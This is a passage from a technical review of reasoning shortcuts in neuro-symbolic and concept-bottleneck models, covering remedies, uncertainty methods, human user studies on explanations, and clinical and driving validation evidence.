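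The benchmark also includes countrss, a program that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It represents each possible map from true to reported concepts as a table of zeros and ones, and writes the requirement that every training answer be correct as a logical formula. Existing software then counts or estimates the formula's solutions, each of which is a map that fits the training answers. For a rule that is true when all three of its input bits are 1, countrss finds 6 maps if the training set has every combination. These are the 6 possible orders of the bits, and only one is correct. For the XOR of three bits, there are 24, because the network can also flip any two bits. With a single training example, the XOR count rises to 192. The count for the all-ones rule rises to 48 if the example's answer is "true" and 336 if it is "false", because a "false" answer narrows down the bits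 much less.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model ten times each. The table gives average F1 scores, first for the answer and then for the concepts. For the last column, they replaced the traffic rules with those for the ambulance.

| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA answers, new rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
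| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's result on MNIST-EvenOdd is the clearest example of a shortcut. It usually gave the right total but almost never identified the digits correctly. Its collapse of 0.61 shows that it used fewer than half of the available digits. Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse on Kand-Logic but still learned poor concepts, so they used all the concept names and often applied them wrongly.

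The other rows are harder to interpret. The concept bottleneck had labels for some concepts, including about 700 labelled examples on SDD-OIA. The ordinary network and CLIP do not report concepts, so the researchers had to extract them from the activations. A low concept score for these two models may therefore partly reflect errors in the extraction.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the example with two sums, labelling one image of a 4 and one of a 3 is enough if the network reads them correctly and generalises to other images of those digits, because the totals then determine the 5 and the 2. Realistic scenes are harder because a flexible network that sees the whole scene might learn the labelled combinations of concepts and misread the others. In the worst case, ruling this out requires labels for every combination, which means about 2.1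 million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

Training on several tasks at once can require fewer concept labels, but someone has to choose tasks that distinguish the concepts and collect answers for each task. In the earlier example, comparing digits left 14 wrong assignments and multiplying them left three, but using both tasks would leave none. Developers can sometimes add a rule instead. If a rule forbids a driving system from reporting a red and a green light together, the system can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light in scenes where the light is green. This only works if the training data include such scenes, and developers can't add a similar rule to addition without changing the task.

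A reconstruction penalty adds a decoder that redraws the input from the reported concepts. It discourages the network from giving 4 and 5 the same value, because the decoder needs different values to draw different digits. The network can still swap the two values, which is why requiring different values removed only 24 of the 59 wrong assignments. The decoder also slows training, and redrawing a whole street from a list of concepts is far harder than redrawing a digit.

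An entropy term requires no labels. It rewards the network for using all its concept values about equally often, which discourages collapse but does not help match those values to the right concepts. Processing objects separately also requires no labels, and for bits under XOR it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one. But it requires a way to isolate each object. In a street scene, the system must outline pedestrians before it has learned to recognize them, or rely on another network to outline them.

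In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), researchers compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores are concept F1:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
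| Entropy, labels and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Combining the entropy term with labels worked very well for two of the systems, although neither alone did much for DeepProbLog. A plausible reason is that the labels tie two digits to their correct values, and the entropy term stops the network from using those two values for all the other digits. Adding reconstruction made little further difference.

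### One labelled example per concept

The prototypes in the last row come from Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method. A network turns each image into a point *z*, and the prototype *p*_c for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability that a new image shows concept *c* depends on its distance from each prototype:

*P*(*c*) = exp(−‖*z* − *p*_c‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖*z* − *p*_j‖²)

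If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer concept has a probability of 0.88. Training still uses the rules and answers, but each correction moves an image's point according to its distance from the prototypes. An image of a 3 that already lies near the labelled 3 is therefore unlikely to end up classified as a 1 just because that would also give the right total.

As a control, Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained the usual network on the same labelled examples. For the first two tasks, they gave it more than 150 additional altered copies. The scores for DeepProbLog show how much of the improvement comes from the prototypes and how much from the labels:

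| Task | Labelled examples | No concept labels | Pretrained on the labels | With prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 9 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The prototypes made a large difference on MNIST-EvenOdd, but on Kand-Logic, pretraining on the labels worked nearly as well, probably because simple coloured shapes vary so little that one example represents all of them. The method also depends on an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

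The driving result is much weaker. The concept F1 was only 0.16, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the unlabelled system, so the improvement may not be reliable. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, so the system used more of its concepts but still mostly got them wrong. Labelling 126 images with 21 concepts each takes only 2,646 judgements, so the obstacle seems to be the images themselves. The prototype method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, but pedestrians on real streets vary in size, position and lighting far more than handwritten digits do.

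Andolfi and Giunchiglia also found that, without prototypes, DeepProbLog's concepts on BDD-OIA got worse as they added more images without concept labels. Those images give the model more answers to fit but no evidence about what the concepts mean. When Marconato and colleagues compared remedies, no method tried on BDD-OIA, including full concept labels, removed all the shortcuts.

### Models that report their uncertainty

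When a developer can't remove a shortcut, it still helps to know which of the system's concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models are usually confident even when they have confused two concepts. A method called bears trains several concept networks, typically 5 to 10, to fit the answers in different ways. For example, one network might predict a pedestrian whenever the car has to stop, while another predicts a red light. Averaging the two gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which tells the user that neither is reliable. If all the networks recognise green lights, the average for that concept stays close to 0 or 1.

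Averaging whole networks also avoids a problem with predicting concepts independently. Suppose a system has learned XOR from images of two bits and is shown a 1 followed by a 0. Its training doesn't determine whether this is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so it should give each a probability of 0.5. If it instead predicts each bit independently, with a 0.5 probability of being 1, it also assigns 0.25 each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its answer is wrong half the time. An ensemble avoids this because each member predicts a combination that gives the right answer.

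NeSyDM achieves something similar with a single diffusion model. It starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy, and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The main drawback of these methods is extra computation. They also don't correct the wrong meanings, and the networks in a set can all learn the same shortcut by chance. Their most practical use may be to decide what to label. Asking people to label only the concepts on which the networks disagree addresses shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by a standard model's confidence.

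### Learning the rules as well

All these examples assume that somebody has supplied the right rules. A system that also has to learn the rules can compensate for a wrong concept with a wrong rule, or learn a wrong rule even when its concepts are correct. Suppose it has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. It could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for all three combinations in training but −1 for the missing one. Checking the concepts wouldn't reveal the problem.

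Some changes are harmless, such as exchanging the names "even" and "odd" and adjusting the rules to match, because a person can repair them by renaming the concepts. But XOR also allows many harmful changes. When a network sees both bits at once and the rule is fixed, it can map each of the four inputs to either of two bit combinations with the same answer, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit. If the system can also learn any yes-or-no rule, 168 pairs of a map and a rule fit. Only eight of these are the intended solution or a version of it with the bits reordered or flipped, which renaming would repair.

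*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures joint reasoning shortcuts and derives conditions under which the data identify both the concepts and the rules. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined. Training with concept labels can produce accurate concepts but the wrong rules. The results also imply limits to a common workaround, training without concept labels and naming the learned concepts afterwards. This can work if the system has only shuffled the names, but renaming cannot separate two digits that the system treats as one.

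### Do pretrained models remove the problem?

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captions, which may act as rough concept labels. To match captions to photographs, a model probably needs to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights. CLIP's results on SDD-OIA are consistent with this, since it lost 0.09 when the traffic rules changed, less than any other model Bortolotti and colleagues tested.

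Pretraining can also make shortcuts harder to notice. On Kand-Logic, CLIP scored 0.99 on answers but only 0.32 on concepts, where it did no better than the ordinary network. Some of that gap may come from extracting the concepts afterwards, but the high answer score would have given a developer no reason to check the concepts. Using a pretrained model to label concepts doesn't avoid the problem, because training then treats that model's mistakes as correct.

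Similar problems occur in language models. Stein and colleagues found that models asked to extract symbols from a problem and write a program to solve it could reach high accuracy with symbols that didn't match the input. These models didn't start with a fixed set of ambiguous rules, so the theory of reasoning shortcuts doesn't directly apply to them.

Jiang and Bansal found an earlier example in question answering. Suppose a system is asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. It should identify Tolkien and then look up his birthplace. But it could correctly answer "Bloemfontein" without identifying the author, by finding a city that a document links to the Orange Free State.

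## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

To catch a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights, a driver has to look at its explanation, notice that it doesn't match the road, and know what to do about it. Only experiments with people can show how often drivers do all three.

### Prediction, reliance and joint accuracy

One common measure is simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's output. In *ConSim* (2025), participants read about the task, study examples with the model's answers and explanations, then predict its answers to new examples. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made before and after people see explanations, which isolates what the explanations add. Because recruiting people is slow, some researchers use a language model as the participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*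 (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations, so a good score from one doesn't show that the explanations would help a person.

Someone who can predict a model may still use it badly. Other studies therefore measure whether people notice its errors and whether they rely on it appropriately, following right advice and overriding wrong advice. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which people follow right advice and *o* the rate at which they override wrong advice, then

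appropriate reliance = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *o*

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should report *a* and *o* separately. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
| --- | --- | --- |
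| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The additional information made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance rose mainly because most of the advice was right. If half the advice had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, appropriate reliance would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

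The most practical measure is the accuracy of the joint decision. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare decisions made with advice and an explanation to decisions made with the same advice alone. A comparison with decisions made without any advice mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice.

### High ratings without explanations

People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for these measures. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck. They then rated the explanations on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. A group that had received no explanations gave an average rating of 0.74, as high as some groups that had seen concepts and could change them. The highest average from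 any group was 0.78.

People's reports of how much they trust AI can also be wrong. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it.

### Emails and sparrows

The largest test of concept bottlenecks with people comes from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of support:

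| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts improved accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with no help, but most of that gain came from the answer. Neither concept condition was significantly better overall than the answer alone. With sparrows, the group that could change concepts did significantly better (86% against 79%) only after the researchers excluded the 30 of its 86 members who never changed one, and the *p*-value of 0.049 was just under the usual threshold. People who chose to use the controls may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

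Concepts did help some people reject the model's wrong answers. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. The result was again only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and it did not recur with sparrows. For sparrows the model got wrong, the averages imply that people were right about 70% of the time unaided but only about 50% when they saw its answer and concepts, although this difference was not statistically significant.

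Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with them. The evidence that easily identified concepts help more is mixed, because the clearest improvement when the advice was wrong came in the email task, where the concepts were more subjective. The two tasks also differed in familiarity, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

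### Dermatologists and melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later diagnosed the same images with an explanation that named a visual characteristic and marked its location. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), usually considered small. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

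Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the studies they cite are about radiology. The AI scored 86.5% on the larger test set these images came from, so the dermatologists might have done better by always accepting its diagnosis.

The explanations may not have been faithful either. The network had one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics, so the diagnosis did not have to follow from the characteristics. An earlier system from the same group did base its diagnosis on the characteristics, calling a lesion a melanoma if it found at least two characteristics of melanoma. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians used that system. Seeing its explanations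 as well as its diagnosis increased their confidence and trust, but not their accuracy, compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. Trust rose more when the explanation overlapped with the clinician's own, which suggests that clinicians trusted the system partly because it agreed with them.

It is unclear which clinicians benefit most. In the earlier study, dermatologists with more experience benefited more from explanations. Chanda and colleagues found no such relationship in 2025, when they measured experience in years instead of by use of dermoscopy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites another clinical study in which only the less experienced clinicians benefited.

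### What happens when people correct the concepts

Researchers usually simulate corrections by replacing a bottleneck's predictions with the true values. Cagliyan and colleagues ran a similar simulation, adding one important concept from the correct class to the caption of each image from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They call this "human intervention", but no people took part, and choosing the concept required knowing the right answer.

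Real users have to find the errors before they can correct them. In each of Bogani and colleagues' studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Including these people, participants changed wrong concepts 33% of the time and right ones 5% of the time for sparrows, compared with 22% and 9% for emails.

Suppose that a share *e* of the model's concepts is wrong and that every change users make stays in place. Users then correct 0.33*e* of the sparrow concepts and wrongly change 0.05(1 − *e*), so they improve the concepts overall only if *e* is greater than 0.05/0.38, or about 13%. For emails, the threshold is about 29%. If 95% of a model's concepts were already correct, users who made mistakes at these rates would make the concepts less accurate overall, whereas simulated corrections can only make them more accurate.

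The Blackjack experiment fits this reasoning. When people changed concepts, they tended to make the better model's moves less accurate, but they maintained or improved the accuracy of a model the researchers had deliberately made worse. Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so, and those who did were not significantly more accurate. Seeing the concepts seemed more useful than changing them. With the better model, players who saw concepts chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its advice. But each group had just 13 people, and Bogani and colleagues point out that sliders may have confused players when a concept could only be true or false.

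Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, using a model with 22 concepts that was right on about 70% of images. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to the concept values. The changes generally made those values more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 altered a diagnosis. The researchers think the model and the doctors gave different weight to the same concepts. Concept leakage could also produce this pattern.

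The doctors' own accuracy was 78.6% for those who made changes and 78.0% for those who didn't. In the 32 cases where they changed a concept, they had agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 82% in the other cases. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts prevents excessive trust. It could equally mean that doctors changed concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

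Furby and colleagues describe a recommender system in which human corrections worked much better. When users edited the concepts that represented their interests, recommendation accuracy rose by 20–47%. Users know their own interests better than any model does, but they don't have that advantage when judging a stranger's skin lesion.

### How much can people use?

Bogani and colleagues showed only six concepts, to limit mental effort. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32, but people may not be able to use that many when making a decision. Both numbers are far below the 112 attributes in the standard concept bottleneck model for bird classification.

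The two melanoma studies also suggest that an explanation can help more when it shows fewer characteristics. The earlier system displayed every characteristic it detected, including doubtful ones, while the later system displayed only the one it was most confident about. Chanda and colleagues think this may partly explain why only the later explanations improved accuracy, although the later classifier was also more accurate and the task simpler. The drawback of showing only one characteristic is that doctors can't check the others that may have influenced the diagnosis.

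Experiments with learned rules show more directly that explanations can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai et al. (2020) taught people simple two-person games using rules from inductive logic programming. When the rules fell within a "cognitive window", meaning that people could absorb and apply them with reasonable effort, participants learned significantly more than those who taught themselves. Rules outside the window made participants perform significantly worse.

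In a later trial, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A good test rules out about half of the possible faults whatever its result. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also received language models' explanations of learned rules, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems.

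Among the 56 people who had done well at the start, the expert explanations had a large advantage over self-teaching on circuits (*d* = 1.08). This was an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup, so the result needs to be replicated. Language model judges had rated the machine-written explanations above templates that had helped people in earlier experiments, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

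### Correcting a driver's beliefs

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested concept explanations in a real car on closed roads. Like CCW-Net, their system, CW-Net, adds a concept layer to a trained driving network. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". There was no vehicle, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

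In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the display gave "close to cyclist" a probability below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started self-driving mode at lower speeds. The display had revealed a fault that the driver could not have seen from the car's behaviour. The researchers later found that the planning network had not responded to the cyclist and that a separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

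They then showed 120 people online these events and a third one. Participants who saw the concepts agreed less with the driver's original, mistaken beliefs than those who saw a generic explanation (3.37 against 5.46, *d* = 1.58). The effect is very large, but the researchers had chosen events where the driver was wrong, and the explanations directly contradicted the beliefs participants rated. The study did not test whether people could predict the car's behaviour in new situations. Predictions based on the display could often be wrong, because the concepts had an average precision of only 23% on held-out data.

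### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Counterfactual explanations describe what would change an AI's answer, and contrastive explanations describe why that answer is better than an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people followed wrong advice about as often with contrastive explanations as with ordinary ones, even when they had made their own decision first, which usually reduces overreliance. The researchers suspect that people find an explanation of why their own choice is inferior especially persuasive, whether or not the AI is right. *Show Me How* (2025) reports signs that novices relied too much on counterfactual explanations from a chatbot, but the study did not measure reliance directly.

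Other kinds of explanation can increase overreliance. In the pilot study in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 70.9% when the AI also displayed predicted outcomes. Explanations based on input features made almost no difference (62.5%). Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan found in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) that high confidence scores made 28 healthcare professionals trust the AI's breast-cancer advice more but diagnose less accurately.

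Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made the mistake easier to see. A visible concept such as "striped chest" should help users notice mistakes because they can compare it with the photograph. A long proof or a list of weights is harder to check.

### How much of this evidence is borrowed?

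The studies by Bogani, Furby and Chanda and their colleagues, including the earlier melanoma study, measured decisions by about 1,000 people. For comparison, some of them worked unaided or saw only the model's answers. Other studies test something narrower. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, 58 people matched highlighted concepts to examples and described them. This tests whether people can recognise the concepts, but not whether the concepts improve decisions.

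There is less evidence on rules. The experiments by Ai and co-workers are mostly about teaching, in which people study an explanation and then work without it. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) tested symbolic arguments on real medical cases, but with only eight physicians.

The evidence on overreliance comes mainly from studies of predicted outcomes, confidence scores and other methods that are neither causal nor neuro-symbolic. Skin-cancer research has the same imbalance. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable systems, of which 17 used explanations based on images and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. Findings about how people treat advice probably apply to causal and neuro-symbolic explanations too, but we can't reliably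 predict a rule's effect on accuracy from a heat map's effect.

The gap is wider for causal methods. None of these experiments gave people causal variables recovered from data, a circuit or the results of interchange interventions. Counterfactual explanations come closest, but they describe a change to the input that would alter the answer, not the mechanism that produces the answer from the input.

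## What has been demonstrated in medicine, driving and other high-stakes uses?

A hospital that wants to use an explained diagnosis needs to know that the model works on its own patients and that the explanation is true of the model. The evidence for this comes in steps, and a system can fail at any of them after passing the earlier ones:

| Rung | What researchers do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
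| Retrospective accuracy | Score the model on stored cases, usually from the source of its training data | Cases elsewhere may look different |
| Checked faithfulness | Change the concepts or rules in the explanation and see whether the output follows | A faithful model may still be inaccurate |
| Outside validation | Run the unchanged model on stored cases from another site | Real cases arrive late or with missing data |
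| Prospective trial | Run it on new cases as they arrive | The benefit may disappear outside the trial |
| Routine use | Monitor it in ordinary work | Equipment, patients and habits change |

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* splits the fourth rung into silent trials and interventional studies. In a silent trial, the model runs alongside normal care and nobody sees its output. Doctors see the output in an interventional study, and only this kind of study can show whether patients benefit. The checked faithfulness rung is unusual because a model can reach hospitals without meeting it.

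### Breast masses at three sites

The IAIA-BL model predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. It compares a mammogram of the mass with typical examples from its training data and scores three kinds of margin: circumscribed (smooth), indistinct and spiculated (spiky). A logistic regression then computes the risk of malignancy from these scores, so the design resembles a concept bottleneck with three concepts. Its developers trained it on 516 images from Duke University. A radiologist had marked the relevant pixels on 15 of these images, and training penalised the model for responding to anything outside the marked pixels.

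In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the model on images from Emory University and iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. They compared it with VGG16, an ordinary image network trained on the same data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

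| | Duke | Emory | iCAD (spiculated margins only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUC, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Share of IAIA-BL's strong responses that fell inside the box around the mass | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Moffett and colleagues conclude that "model interpretability can generalize even when performance does not". That is true only of which part of the image the model uses. At Emory, the model's AUC for indistinct margins was 0.50, so an explanation based on that margin type pointed to the right part of the image but was no better than a guess about what was there. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* notes more generally that a heat map highlighting the edge of a nodule doesn't show whether the model responded to spikes, lobes or texture. Radiologists at Emory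 had also drawn the boxes more loosely, which may partly explain the perfect score there.

Some of the fall in margin AUC may reflect disagreement between radiologists, who often label margins differently. One radiologist labelled all the Duke images, whereas several labelled the others. The malignancy results are more reliable because biopsies determined which masses were malignant. IAIA-BL's AUC for malignancy fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, and VGG16's fell from 0.88 to 0.80. (The paper also gives 0.84 for IAIA-BL at Emory, which conflicts with its reported drop of 0.10.) With thresholds chosen on the Duke data, both models caught 26 of Emory's 27 malignant images, but IAIA-BL wrongly flagged 65 of the 76 benign ones and VGG16 wrongly flagged 43. The confidence intervals for the AUCs overlap, so the study doesn't establish that VGG16, the ordinary network, is better.

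The last step of IAIA-BL's explanation is faithful by construction, because the model computes the risk from the margin scores. The earlier step, from the image to those scores, is less certain because Moffett and colleagues neither edited a margin in an image to check that the right score changed nor replaced the model's scores with a radiologist's.

### Sixty-two concepts for a polyp

*Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sorts colonoscopy images into conventional polyps, malignant ones and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale and easy to miss. The network outputs values for 62 concepts from clinical classification systems, such as "pale whitish surface", and a linear layer computes the diagnosis from those values. On 508 images from one hospital,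 its average F1 was 95.20%, compared with 94.97% for the same network without concepts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.62 to 3.08 percentage points, so using concepts did not measurably lower F1, but a small drop is still possible.

The concept labels came from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical vision-language model, rather than from doctors. BiomedCLIP scored how well patches of each image matched each concept's description, and the researchers trained the network to produce concept values close to those scores. When they removed this training objective, nothing tied the 62 values to their names, but the F1 was still 92.90%. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the values represent the concepts they are named after.

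To check how the model used its concepts, Ji and colleagues set each one to zero in turn, in a version trained with different settings. Removing any single concept lowered the F1 by at most 0.80 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75. They suggest that the model combines many features, as endoscopists do. The same result would occur if information about the diagnosis had leaked into many concepts, which would make their names almost interchangeable. Some concepts, such as "invasive-appearing mass lesion" for malignant polyps, also nearly restate the diagnosis. Comparing the concept values with expert labels, or removing whole groups of related concepts, would be more informative.

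The accuracy figures may be too high for both networks. The researchers had no patient or lesion identifiers, so images of the same polyp could appear in both the training and the test data. All the serrated-lesion images were also 1,280 × 720 pixels, whereas images in the other two groups were 1,920 × 1,080. Resizing them all to 512 × 512 may have left differences in sharpness that a network could use as a shortcut to identify serrated lesions.

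### Rules that can reject a language model's answer

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, reviewed 21 studies that combine a language model with rules, an ontology or a knowledge graph. In the strictest design, the symbolic part has a veto:

1. The language model proposes an answer.
2. The rules check it.
3. If it breaks a rule, the language model receives the errors and tries again.
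4. After a set number of failures, the system gives no answer.

Tan and colleagues used this design to diagnose sleep disorders, with the rules written in the logic language Prolog. On a dataset of 1,797 cases, the system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-3.5 reasoning in words. The review lists the system's language model as Llama3-8B, so the two systems differed in both language model and rules, and we can't tell from this comparison how much the rules contributed. The explanation is a logical proof that faithfully records the check, but the review reports no separate test of whether the facts in the proof were right.

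Other systems in the review show how such facts can go wrong. One failed to match the phrase "liver gunk" to any medical concept. Another stated that exercise causes sepsis, despite drawing on a knowledge graph. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* describes a system for inflamed gallbladders in which a neural network extracts findings from clinical notes, a similarity search matches them to the terms in the system's rules, and the system then applies those rules. After a mistake in either of the first two steps, the reasoning would look sound but rest on wrong facts about the patient.

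Gorenshtein and colleagues report that designs with a veto had the largest median improvement over their baselines, 40%, compared with 9% for designs that only process the language model's output afterwards. The tasks and baselines differed between studies, so this is suggestive at best. The review's risk-of-bias ratings are also inconsistent, with all 21 studies rated high in the text but 15 rated low in the table. The drawbacks are clearer. Systems with a veto took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, one cost 100 times as much as its alternative, and another used cancer-staging rules that took experts 18 months to write.

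### Further up the ladder in medicine

A model for early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has much stronger outside validation than IAIA-BL. According to *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, it performed about as well as an ordinary network on ten external datasets, and its developers then tested its explanations with image readers in a retrospective study. The result supports Rudin's view that interpretable models can be accurate. It doesn't directly support causal or neuro-symbolic methods, because the explanations are maps of suspicious regions rather than named concepts or rules.

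*PANDIA*, a concept bottleneck for assessing pain in newborns, connects to health records and "integrates with existing NICU workflows" (those of neonatal intensive care). These features are useful, but they aren't evidence that babies receive better care. *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (2024) reports that its concepts matched senior doctors' judgement and substantially helped junior doctors diagnose rare eye tumours. That is closer to evidence of a benefit, though the study wasn't a trial with patients.

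These designs are a small part of the field. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) found 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024, of which only 7 used methods based on concepts, prototypes or causal models. Only 193 of the 371 validated their explanations. Of those, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative measures alone. Expert approval mostly tests plausibility, so faithfulness has received very little attention in cancer imaging.

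### Driving and flight

Rountree and colleagues tested faithfulness directly for driving and flight, but only in simulators, including one in which an aircraft follows another. When 10% of the concept labels used in training were wrong, the share of the effect that came from concepts actually present fell from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task. Concept accuracy stayed at about 96%, so an aviation regulator who checked only that measure would have missed the drop.

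Kenny and colleagues ran a driving demonstration in a real car on a closed road, but the few selected events from it are weaker evidence than a trial would be. On real dashcam images, neuro-symbolic systems still misidentify most of their concepts.

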